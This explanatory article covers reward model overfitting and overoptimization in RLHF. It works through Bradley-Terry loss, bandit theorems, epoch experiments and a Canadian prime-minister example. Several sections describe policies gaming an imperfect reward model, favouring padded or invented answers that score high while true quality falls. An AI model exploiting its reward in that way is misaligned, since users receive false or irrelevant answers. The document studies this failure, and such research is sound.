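# Reward Model Overfitting and Its Effect on Factuality and Relevance in RLHF

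## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to overfit?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Having people judge every answer the model writes during training would cost far too much, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgments. They then adjust the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF first became known for its use on simulated robots and Atari games (*RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024). By 2023 it had become the central method for fine-tuning chatbots such as GPT-4 and Claude, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

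A machine-learning model overfits when more training improves its fit to its training examples but worsens its predictions about new ones. A reward model's training examples are human judgments, usually choices between two answers. The worry is that an overfitted reward model gives high scores to bad answers, the language model learns to write those answers, and users read answers that are false or irrelevant. It is unclear whether this happens, partly because people use "overfitting" for several different faults.

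### From a question to a trained model

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses the question "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" as an example. The full answer has two names, because Arthur Meighen took over from Sir Robert Borden in July of that year.

RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning. A person writes a good answer to a prompt, and engineers train a pretrained language model to give each successive word of that answer a higher probability. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, as they report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Written answers are expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*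 (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

Reward-model training therefore uses comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same question, for instance:

- Answer A: "Sir Robert Borden was prime minister until July 1920, when Arthur Meighen succeeded him."
- Answer B: "Arthur Meighen was the ninth prime minister of Canada, from 1920 to 1926."

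Answer B gets the dates wrong, since Meighen lost office in December 1921 and returned only for a few months in 1926. It also leaves out Borden. A labeler who knows this picks A. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 such pairs. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$.

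To connect scores with choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $y_w$ is the response that the person chose and $y_l$ the one that lost, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if A scores two points higher. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them, and a single score of 3.2 can't be interpreted as a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this last point about applications that need a confidence level.

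Training then minimizes the pairwise cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people really made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.13 for a two-point gap in the right direction, 0.69 for a tie, and 2.13 for a two-point gap in the wrong direction. No finite gap brings the loss to zero, and widening the gap on a training pair that the model already ranks correctly still lowers the loss a little.

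The last stage trains the language model itself, now called the policy. It needs prompts but no new human labels. The policy writes an answer about Canada in 1920, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since the reward model is imperfect, developers also hold the policy near its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model from the first stage:

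$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. An answer whose probability has risen from 1% to 10% contributes $\log 10$, or about 2.3, each time the policy samples it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence from the reference policy.

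This objective has an exact solution, which Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, use to analyse the whole procedure:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Small scoring errors grow in the exponential. Suppose the reward model gives answer B one point more than it deserves. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of B against A in the optimal policy rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

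In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible answer, so developers approach the solution in small steps, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy samples answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model, whose weights are now fixed, scores each finished answer. Training subtracts the KL penalty at each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A separate value model predicts the remaining reward from the question and the text so far. A token's advantage measures how much better things went after it than the value model predicted. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. It also clips each change, so moving a token's probability beyond a set ratio within one update doesn't improve the objective any further. The policy then samples new answers, and the process repeats. Late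 in training, the reward model is therefore scoring on-policy responses, from a policy that its own earlier scores have changed.

Best-of-n sampling doesn't require this training. The policy generates $n$ answers to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, so any change in quality comes from selection alone. A larger $n$ makes the batch more likely to contain an excellent answer, but also more likely to contain a bad answer that the reward model overrates.

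### Three failures under one name

In the strict sense, a reward model overfits when it fails on new judgments of the same kind as its training data. To detect this, engineers set some comparisons aside and track the model's loss on them. If this held-out loss starts rising while the training loss keeps falling, the model is overfitting, and any further training is over-training. Ouyang and colleagues saw this after about one pass through their data.

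A reward model can also err under distribution shift, predicting held-out choices well but misjudging responses unlike any it trained on. Liu and colleagues distinguish between $P_0$, the distribution of prompt-response pairs behind the training data, and $P_{\hat\pi}$, the distribution of pairs that the optimized policy produces. Good predictions under $P_0$ don't guarantee good predictions under $P_{\hat\pi}$. Casper and colleagues note that many different reward functions can fit the same set of comparisons even in the limit of infinite data. These functions can disagree outside those comparisons, so more data from $P_0$ may not help.

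Overoptimization requires both a faulty reward model and a policy trained against it. Training moves the policy towards the responses that score highest, including those the reward model overrates. The proxy reward, which is the score the policy trains against, goes up while true quality goes down. Zhu and colleagues distinguish this "reward overoptimization" from "reward overfitting", although they trace both to the same cause. In many experiments, a larger reward model stands in for human judgment, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes. The larger model's score, called the gold reward, first rises and then falls as the policy trains.

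The Canadian question shows how the last two failures can happen without overfitting. Suppose every answer in the comparison data is one or two sentences long, and among these short answers the one with more names and dates is nearly always better, because it mentions both Borden and Meighen. A reward model could predict people's choices very well by counting names and dates. Its loss on held-out short answers would fall throughout training, so it would not have overfitted. But it could still make a gross error under distribution shift. It would give a high score to an eight-sentence answer that digresses into Meighen's later career and includes two made-up cabinet posts, because that answer contains many names and dates.

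If the policy never writes such answers, the error does no harm. But PPO tends to lead the policy toward them, since each extra name earns a little more reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) explains that training continuously queries the reward model on fresh samples that may lie outside its training distribution, where poor responses can get high scores. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving toward such responses but does not prevent it.

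Selection can inflate scores even without a shift. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) discusses a simple case in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers of equal quality, all of the familiar kind, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will overstate that answer's quality by about 1.8 points on average, while the score of a randomly picked answer is right on average. Independent noise wastes effort and makes the gains look bigger than they are, but it can't make best-of-n worse than a random pick on average. For quality to drop below its starting point, the errors have to tend to raise the scores of worse answers, as the name-counting errors do.

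### Loss, accuracy and calibration

Held-out loss, the usual sign of overfitting, reflects both accuracy and calibration, and one can change without the other. A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that people chose. Calibration is how closely its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Among all the pairs where a calibrated model gives one response an 80% chance of being chosen, people choose that response 80% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures calibration separately, on a task where a reward model must pick the best of four responses.

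Suppose a reward model ranks eight of ten held-out pairs as people did and the other two the opposite way, with the same score gap in every pair. It ranks all its training pairs correctly. Further training widens the gap without changing any ranking.

| Score gap | Probability on the higher-scoring response | Held-out accuracy | Held-out loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.51 |
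| 1.39 | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 4.60 | 99% | 80% | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The held-out loss is lowest where the probability matches the accuracy, at 80%. It then rises, and by the last row it exceeds 0.69, the loss of a model that gives every response the same score. Almost all of the loss in that row comes from the two misranked pairs, which contribute 4.6 each. Accuracy stays the same throughout, so the severe overfitting is visible only in the loss.

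Reward models trained on real preference data are prone to this kind of overconfidence. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so a reward model that assigns 99% probability to one response in nearly every pair cannot be well calibrated, even though moving toward such confidence keeps lowering the training loss.

How much this affects the policy depends on how developers use the scores. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so stretching every gap by the same factor changes nothing. In the KL-penalized objective, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the policy moves further from its starting model than intended. Retuning $\beta$ can undo this, but subtracting a constant from the scores, as Ouyang and colleagues did before the reinforcement-learning stage, cannot. Over-training won't necessarily stretch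 all the gaps equally, though, and if it stretches some more than others, the rankings of new responses can change too. That would lose information that no choice of $\beta$ can restore.

### Factuality, relevance and completeness

Factuality means that the claims in a response are true. Wu and colleagues use a narrower test in QA-Feedback, their dataset of long answers with human annotations. Every question comes with passages of text, and an annotator marks any fact that is incorrect or that the passages do not support, so even a true statement counts as an error if it comes from outside the passages. Relevance means that each part of the response bears on the question, though QA-Feedback's relevance label also covers repetition and incoherence. Completeness means that the response contains all the information the question calls for.

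Answer B is fully relevant, but it gives wrong dates and omits Borden, so it fails on factuality and completeness. "Sir Robert Borden was prime minister in 1920" is true and relevant but incomplete. If answer A also said that Meighen led the Conservative Party again from 1941 to 1942, it would be true and complete but partly irrelevant. Annotators do not check the facts in a passage they have already marked as irrelevant, so an invented detail in padding counts only against relevance, and measured factuality can be higher than the text's actual factuality.

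For over-training to make answers less factual and less relevant, four things have to happen in order:

1. Training the reward model too long makes its predictions of new human judgments worse.
2. The damage reaches the policy's own responses, and reaches their ranking as well as the size of the gaps.
3. The policy gains reward by moving towards responses that the reward model now overrates.
4. Those responses contain more false or irrelevant statements than the ones they replace.

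Any of these steps may fail to happen. The held-out loss may rise only because the reward model is overconfident, as in the table. The new errors may affect only responses that the policy rarely writes, or the KL penalty may keep the policy from reaching those responses. Even a policy that exploits its reward model may only learn to open every answer with a compliment, and still get the dates of Borden and Meighen right.

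## What happens when a reward model is trained too long?

For several years, the usual advice was to train a reward model for only one epoch, which is one full pass through the training data. The advice goes back to InstructGPT. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by up to 50% still produced a similar reward model. But with more than one epoch, the model quickly fitted its training comparisons, and its loss on held-out comparisons became obviously worse.

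That is evidence that a reward model trained too long predicts new judgments less well, which is the first step towards worse answers. It doesn't establish whether the model also ranks responses less accurately or only its confidence suffers, and results from later experiments are mixed.

### How one epoch can already be too many

InstructGPT's reward model overfitted within a single epoch when its developers first trained it on pairs of responses from all prompts, shuffled into one dataset. A labeler's ranking of nine responses to a prompt yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. With the pairs shuffled, the same response could be used in up to eight separate weight updates per epoch.

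Suppose a labeler who doesn't know Canadian history ranks nine answers about the prime minister in 1920 and puts answer B, with its wrong dates, at the top. B then wins eight comparisons. Training on them is nearly the same as repeating one comparison eight times. The other response in the pair changes, but all eight results come from one person's ranking, whereas eight independent labelers would probably have disagreed somewhere. The first update raises B's score, perhaps through a phrase like "ninth prime minister" that occurs nowhere else in the data, and the next seven can raise it further through the same phrase.

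Nine responses have 9! = 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, while the 36 pairwise comparisons it produces could carry 36 bits if they were independent. The shuffled dataset therefore looks about twice as large as it is, and the overstatement is greater if labelers make mistakes.

The developers stopped the overfitting within the epoch by putting all of a prompt's pairs into the same batch, so that a response's eight comparisons contributed to one update. This also took less compute, since the model had to process each response only once. Held-out loss and held-out accuracy both improved considerably. The gain in accuracy suggests that repeated exposure did more than make the model overconfident, because correcting overconfidence alone would have improved the loss without changing how the model ranked responses. But the developers gave no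 figures, and the fix also changed how many comparisons went into each update, so the improvement may not come entirely from removing repetition.

Later developers mostly stayed at one or two epochs. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) trained reward models on up to 400,000 comparisons and kept 1% aside for validation. It used two epochs with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Validation loss levelled off during the second epoch, and a third brought no improvement. When training all the weights, the researchers stopped after one epoch because they considered full training more prone to overfitting. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in RLHF, trained its reward models until held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs.

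By 2025 the rule of training reward models for only one epoch was loosening. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) list several recent models trained for two or more epochs, including Skywork-Reward and OffsetBias. They add that developers who use several epochs don't discuss the experiments behind that choice.

### A three-armed bandit

Zhu and colleagues study why more training on the same judgments can make a reward model worse by reducing the problem to a multi-armed bandit, a choice among a few options ("arms") with fixed rewards. Each arm stands for a possible response to a single prompt. The reward model is only a table with one score per arm, not a neural network, so any overfitting has to come from the data and the loss.

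Three arms have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of arm 1 with arm 2 and one comparison of arm 1 with arm 3. The Bradley-Terry model generates the results, so arm 1 beats either of the others with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$.

The thousand comparisons cause no trouble. Arm 1 wins about 731 of them, and the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the observed frequency:

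$$\hat r_1 - \hat r_2 = \log\frac{731}{269} \approx 1.00,$$

which is the true difference.

Suppose arm 3 wins its only comparison, which is against arm 1. The loss on that pair is 0.31 when arm 3 leads by one point, 0.007 at five points and 0.00005 at ten, and no finite lead brings it to zero. Because no other comparison limits arm 3's score, fully minimizing the loss drives $\hat r_3 - \hat r_1$ to $+\infty$. If arm 1 wins instead, the difference goes to $-\infty$ for the same reason.

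The reward model overfits in both cases, with estimates infinitely far from the truth, but the policy suffers only when arm 3 wins. With probability 0.73, arm 1 wins. The reward model then scores arm 3 far too low, but a policy that picks the highest-scoring arm still picks the best one. With probability 0.27, arm 3 wins and the policy picks an arm worth nothing.

Zhu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For any number of comparisons $n$ above 500, there is a three-armed problem in which, with probability at least 0.09,

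$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) - \mathcal{L}(r^*) \ge C$$

for any $C$, however large. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the expected loss on new comparisons, $\hat r$ is the fully trained reward and $r^*$ the true one. In the proof, each comparison involves arm 3 with probability $1/n$. The chance that arm 3 comes up exactly once is $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$, which is at least 0.36. It then wins with probability above 0.26, and the product is just over 0.09. With that same probability, a policy that follows the learned scores without restraint loses the full point of reward.

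The figure of 0.09 understates the probability of an unbounded expected loss. It leaves out the cases where arm 1 wins the only comparison. The expected loss is unbounded in those cases too, because arm 3 would still win 27% of new comparisons and the model gives those wins a probability of zero. Zhu and colleagues add that with more arms, the probability of an arbitrarily large loss can be close to 1.

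The theorem only establishes that such problems exist, so real preference data may not resemble them. If the mix of comparisons stays fixed while the dataset grows, the estimated rewards converge to the true ones and the overfitting disappears. In the hard case, the overfitting persists because arm 3 becomes rarer as $n$ grows.

Real data is in one way even more lopsided than the example, since most responses appear in only a few comparisons. But a neural network uses the same weights to score every response, so evidence about one answer also affects the scores of similar answers. The closest real counterpart to arm 3 is therefore probably a rare *kind* of response, such as an answer that lists cabinet posts when almost no others do.

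Zhu and colleagues also simulated bandits with 10 and 20 arms and only 60 comparisons. With the standard loss, the error on new comparisons rose as training went on, and policies that closely followed the learned scores lost true reward. They used one random seed, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism, but we can't infer from it how often the mechanism occurs.

### Stopping early in the bandit

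A second theorem in the same paper helps explain why stopping early works. Start with equal scores for all arms and take one gradient step on the whole dataset, with a step size $\alpha$. Then for any two arms $a$ and $a'$,

$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(a') = \alpha\Big[\big(n_+(a) - n_-(a)\big) - \big(n_+(a') - n_-(a')\big)\Big],$$

where $n_+$ counts an arm's wins and $n_-$ its losses. The reason is simple. With equal scores, the model predicts 50% for every comparison, so every win raises the winner's score by the same amount and lowers the loser's by as much. An arm's score after one step is its net number of wins times a constant.

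Arm 1 nets about 462 wins against arm 2, and arm 3 can net one at most. Here is the unlucky case, in which arm 3 wins its comparison:

| Arm | True reward | Net wins | Rank after one step | Rank after full minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +461 | First | Second |
| 2 | 0 | −462 | Third | Third |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | Second | First |

One misleading result can't outweigh several hundred sound ones, so the early-stopped model has the right arm on top.

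Suppose each comparison in the unlucky case moves the two scores involved by 0.001 times the prediction error, and training repeats the whole dataset. After ten passes, arm 1 leads arm 2 by more than 0.99 points, which is almost exactly right. Arm 3 gets only one small push per pass, so it needs about 600 passes to overtake arm 1. Stopping between those points lets the model learn from the thousand comparisons before the single one puts arm 3 ahead.

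A reward model can rank a rare response wrongly long before its expected loss on new comparisons rises noticeably. When arm 3's learned reward reaches arm 1's, the average loss is only about 0.0001 higher than with the true rewards, because arm 3 appears in one comparison in a thousand. From then on, best-of-n sampling would choose the wrong arm whenever its samples included arm 3. The extreme outcome in the theorem comes much later, because arm 3's lead grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training passes. A ten-point lead would take about 15 million passes.

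Stopping early can also produce wrong rankings. Arms 2 and 3 both have a true reward of zero, yet after one step arm 3 ranks far above arm 2 because arm 2 has had many more chances to lose. The mistake is harmless in this example, since arm 1 is better than both and still ranks first. But if arm 2 had a true reward of 0.5, arm 1 would beat it only 62% of the time, and arm 2 would still lose about 245 more comparisons than it won. Arm 3 would therefore still rank above arm 2, despite being worse.

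Zhu and colleagues describe early stopping as penalizing arms (candidate responses) that the model has seen less often in training. That is true when the competing arm has won many more comparisons than it has lost. But a rarely seen arm stays near its starting score, so it ranks above a competitor that has lost many more comparisons than it has won. If the good response isn't among a policy's options, an early-stopped reward model may therefore score a strange, untested response above a familiar, mediocre one.

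One epoch is also much longer than one gradient step. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts in batches of 64, or more than 500 updates per epoch. The theorem describes the very start of training, so it explains the one-epoch rule only by analogy. Zhu and colleagues note that scores after a single step may still be far from the truth, and this is part of their argument for iterative data smoothing, a method that softens the labels as training proceeds.

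### Loss curves for 125 million to 3 billion parameters

In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues then tested neural networks. They took the prompts and responses from HH, a public dataset of conversations that people had judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, and replaced the human labels with synthetic ones. They treated the scores from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards and picked the winner of each pair at random, using the Bradley-Terry probabilities for those scores. They trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels.

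With the standard loss, the reward models began to overfit after one to two epochs. The largest has 24 times as many parameters as the smallest, so changing the size within this range didn't remove the problem. The labels may have had more to do with it, because a random draw sometimes marks the worse response as the winner. A network with enough capacity can memorize those wrong labels, which lowers its training loss.

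On a second dataset, of summaries of Reddit posts, Zhu and colleagues write that test accuracy did not drop significantly "like HH", so the rankings mostly stayed the same. On HH, the over-trained models lost accuracy as well as calibration, which means they reversed the ranking of some held-out pairs. Overconfidence alone therefore can't explain the HH result. That result concerns responses of the same kind as the training data, so it doesn't show what happens with the policy's own responses.

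In the paper's policy experiment, Zhu and colleagues used PPO to train policies against two reward models, one from standard training and one from iterative data smoothing. For both methods, they used the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) with the lowest evaluation loss. Neither reward model was over-trained, so the experiment doesn't show how further epochs would have affected the policy. The policy trained against the standard model still overoptimized within a few thousand steps, which suggests that stopping reward model training on time may not prevent overoptimization. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, so the penalty did little to restrain the policies.

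A direct test would be to save two reward model checkpoints from the same training run, one from when held-out loss is lowest and one from much later, and train a policy against each.

### Four epochs on the same comparisons

Something close to that test sits in a footnote of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who ran it to answer a different question. Their gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled pairs of responses, and smaller proxy reward models trained on those labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues wondered whether those proxies had simply received too few weight updates, so they repeated the data:

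| Distinct comparisons | Epochs | Comparisons processed | Validation loss | Gold score after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.686 | Baseline |
| 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 0.684 | No change |
| 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 | 0.655 | Substantially better |

Repeating the comparisons didn't help, but collecting four times as many did. The validation loss fell slightly over the four epochs, from 0.686 to 0.684, so by the usual definition these reward models had not overfitted. They had hardly learned anything, since equal scores for every response would give a loss of 0.693. A policy trained on a reward that close to random has little quality to lose, so this result doesn't show that four epochs are harmless or contradict the InstructGPT developers and Zhu and colleagues. Even after four epochs, the models had processed only 8,000 comparisons, less than a tenth of the 90,000 that Gao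 and colleagues used for their main experiments. The reported results are also averages over reward models of different sizes, so gains in a small model and losses in a large one could cancel out.

Gao and colleagues also labelled their data differently from Zhu and colleagues. They always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, so their labels had no noise. With labels like these, arm 1 of the three-armed bandit would win all 1,001 comparisons. Fully minimizing the loss would still push its lead over arm 3 towards infinity, but that would be correct, because arm 1 would win every future comparison as well. Noise-free labels therefore remove the one cause of overfitting that Zhu and colleagues analysed, though a network could still overfit by picking up accidental features of its training responses.

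Human labels are noisy, as the disagreements among InstructGPT's labelers showed. On this point, the experiments of Zhu and colleagues are probably the better guide to RLHF in practice. The footnote's lasting lesson is that training four times on a small set of judgments is no substitute for collecting four times as many.

### What a second and third epoch changed in 2025

In a larger experiment, Malik and colleagues trained reward models for one, two and three epochs at several learning rates and tested them on their benchmark. In most of its categories, a reward model scores four responses to a prompt and must give the only correct one the highest score, so guessing yields 25% accuracy. Two categories are close to factuality and relevance. In "factuality", the three wrong responses contain errors, and in "focus", they are off-topic or otherwise fail to answer the prompt.

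The starting models were Tulu 3 8B SFT, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The training comparisons came from two collections, the Tulu mix of about 270,000 pairs and the Skywork mix of about 80,000. Each cell below gives the score after one, two and three epochs:

| Starting model, data, learning rate | Average of all six categories | Factuality | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
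| Tulu, Tulu mix, 0.000001 | 57.2 / 60.1 / 60.0 | 68.0 / 70.9 / 70.3 | 54.7 / 58.6 / 67.3 |
| Tulu, Tulu mix, 0.000003 | 60.0 / 63.5 / 61.9 | 70.3 / 74.3 / 67.8 | 59.8 / 71.3 / 69.7 |
| Tulu, Tulu mix, 0.00002 | 55.6 / 52.9 / 49.8 | 65.7 / 61.7 / 57.3 | 57.4 / 56.6 / 62.2 |
| Tulu, Skywork mix, 0.000003 | 65.6 / 66.7 / 66.1 | 62.9 / 62.9 / 65.9 | 82.6 / 93.7 / 88.7 |
| Qwen, Tulu mix, 0.000003 | 63.4 / 63.7 / 62.2 | 73.3 / 69.1 / 66.7 | 63.2 / 76.0 / 74.5 |

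(The column headings in the paper's own epoch table are out of order. The category names here follow its main results table, which repeats several of the same rows.)

At the highest learning rate, every additional epoch lowered the average. At the lower rates, a second epoch raised it by 0.3 to 3.5 points and a third lowered it by 0.1 to 1.6. A higher learning rate moves the weights further with each update, so "too long" evidently can't mean a fixed number of epochs.

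Some of the differences are too small to mean much. Two of the paper's reward models with the same listed starting model, data, learning rate and number of epochs scored 60.0 and 59.1, so a gain of about a point may be chance. Malik and colleagues also note that eight of their 18 best models, one for each combination of starting model and data, had trained for two epochs. After the first experiments they had tried only one and two epochs, dropping three, so eight of 18 is about what one would expect if the second epoch made no difference. They conclude only that more than one epoch can help in some cases, and add that it did not inherently hurt the policies trained against these models.

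Between one and three epochs of training, the focus score rose in all five settings. The factuality score fell in three of them, by 2.5, 8.4 and 6.6 points, and rose by 2.3 and 3.0 in the other two. With 475 factuality prompts, each score has a sampling error of about two points, so the small changes could be noise, but the drops of 8.4 and 6.6 points are less likely to be. In those two settings, the reward model got worse at recognizing the accurate answer while it got better at recognizing the one that addressed the prompt.

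Malik and colleagues don't investigate this split. One speculative explanation is that an off-topic answer can often be recognized from its vocabulary, which repeated training can reinforce, whereas recognizing a wrong date in an otherwise good answer requires knowledge from pretraining, which heavy fine-tuning may weaken. If the pattern is real, over-training would not damage factuality and relevance together. A longer-trained reward model might detect that an answer has drifted into Meighen's later career but fail to detect that it gives the wrong year for his defeat.

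These scores have the opposite limitation to the InstructGPT result. They measure how well a reward model ranks responses from many different models to new prompts, which is closer to its task during policy training than ranking a held-out slice of its own data. But the paper doesn't report held-out losses for the same runs, so readers can't tell which of these reward models were over-trained in the strict sense.

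### When the loss and the ranking disagree

These studies appear to conflict largely because they measured different things. The InstructGPT developers found that extra epochs worsened the loss. *A Long Way to Go* measured accuracy instead, and in one analysis where reward models trained for five epochs, accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't fall significantly, even by the end. Both results can be true of the same model, since overconfidence raises the loss even when accuracy stays the same.

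Ordinary supervised fine-tuning shows the same divergence more clearly. InstructGPT's fine-tuned models overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, but their developers trained them for 16 because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in recent models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose until the eighth, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. As it rose, a separate judge's scores for answer quality held steady or improved.

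The comparison with fine-tuned language models is only an analogy. A fine-tuned model can write good answers even with badly calibrated probabilities. A reward model has to rank answers written by others, including those a policy found by searching for high scores, and that search may find an error that would never matter in writing answers. Unlike the fine-tuned models, some reward models also lost accuracy with more training, both on HH and at the highest learning rate Malik and colleagues used.

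Researchers disagree about whether a reward model's validation loss predicts how well it holds up when a policy is optimized against it. Gao and colleagues proposed that two reward models with the same validation loss should hold up equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, and they found weak evidence for this. If that extended to training time, an over-trained reward model would be about as bad as an under-trained one with the same loss. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* gives a reason to doubt this. Its 44-million-parameter reward models all trained for five epochs on labels without added noise and ended with slightly different validation losses. The model with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. However, those differences in loss were small, and training a reward model far past its best epoch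 could change its loss by much more.

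## Why does a reward model fail on the policy's own responses?

Two effects combine to make a reward model fail on the policy's own responses. First, the policy moves away from the responses that the reward model learned from, so the scores become less reliable. This shift alone would produce errors in both directions. Second, optimization favors the responses that score highest, which include those the reward model overrates as well as good ones. The policy soon stops producing responses that the reward model underrates, so the overestimates remain.

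Since neither effect requires over-training, falling quality during policy training is no proof that anyone trained the reward model too long.

### A rare answer with too high a score

Suppose the policy can give only three answers to the question about Canada's prime minister in 1920. Two are the earlier answers A and B, and the third is a long answer C that digresses into Meighen's later career and invents two cabinet posts.

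| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 29.9% | 1 | 1 |
| B, wrong dates | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| C, padded and partly invented | 0.1% | −1 | 2 |

The reward model scores A and B correctly but scores C three points too high. If labelers compare pairs of answers from this policy, C appears in about one pair in 500, so the error can lower held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is too small a drop to notice.

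Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the KL coefficient as $\lambda$. In that notation, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results, so a smaller $\lambda$ means less restraint. For the three answers, this gives:

| $\lambda$ | A | B | C | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
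| No optimization | 29.9% | 70% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 53% | 46% | 0.5% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 1/3 | 84% | 10% | 6% | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 1/5 | 66% | 1% | 33% | 1.32 | 0.33 |
| 1/10 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 1.99 | −0.97 |

The early gains are almost entirely real, because the policy is replacing B with A. Once B is nearly gone, the score can rise further only if C replaces A. C starts out about 1/300 as likely as A, but at $\lambda = 1/10$ its one-point advantage multiplies its odds relative to A by about 22,000. The average score rises with each row of the table, so it doesn't reveal when C starts replacing A.

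Best-of-n sampling produces the same pattern. A batch of 15 answers nearly always contains A and rarely contains C, so the selected answer's true reward averages about 0.97. With 1,000 answers, the batch contains C 63% of the time, and the average falls to −0.26.

Underscoring a response would do little harm, as in the three-armed bandit. If C were instead an excellent answer that the reward model scored three points too low, users would miss a good answer, but nothing would get worse.

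Gans gives a general version that splits the score into true acceptability and a spurious feature that happened to earn rewards in the preference data. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the spurious feature can come to dominate the policy's choice. The danger is greatest when the feature accompanies good answers in the preference data but not in deployment, which might be true of the number of names and dates. The result is theoretical, and Gans does not estimate how often this happens.

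### The rise and fall in real language models

To observe this pattern in a language model, researchers need the true reward of a very large number of responses. Human judgments on that scale would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a gold reward model. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. All scores were shifted so that the starting policy averaged zero.

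One of their printed examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| Batch size $n$ | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, with swirling air and sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that damages passing vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

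The correct answer won among ten candidates but lost to a nonsensical one among a hundred. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, which shows a weakness of the design: a gold reward can itself be wrong about facts. Results for single questions are erratic, and clean trends appear only in averages over many questions.

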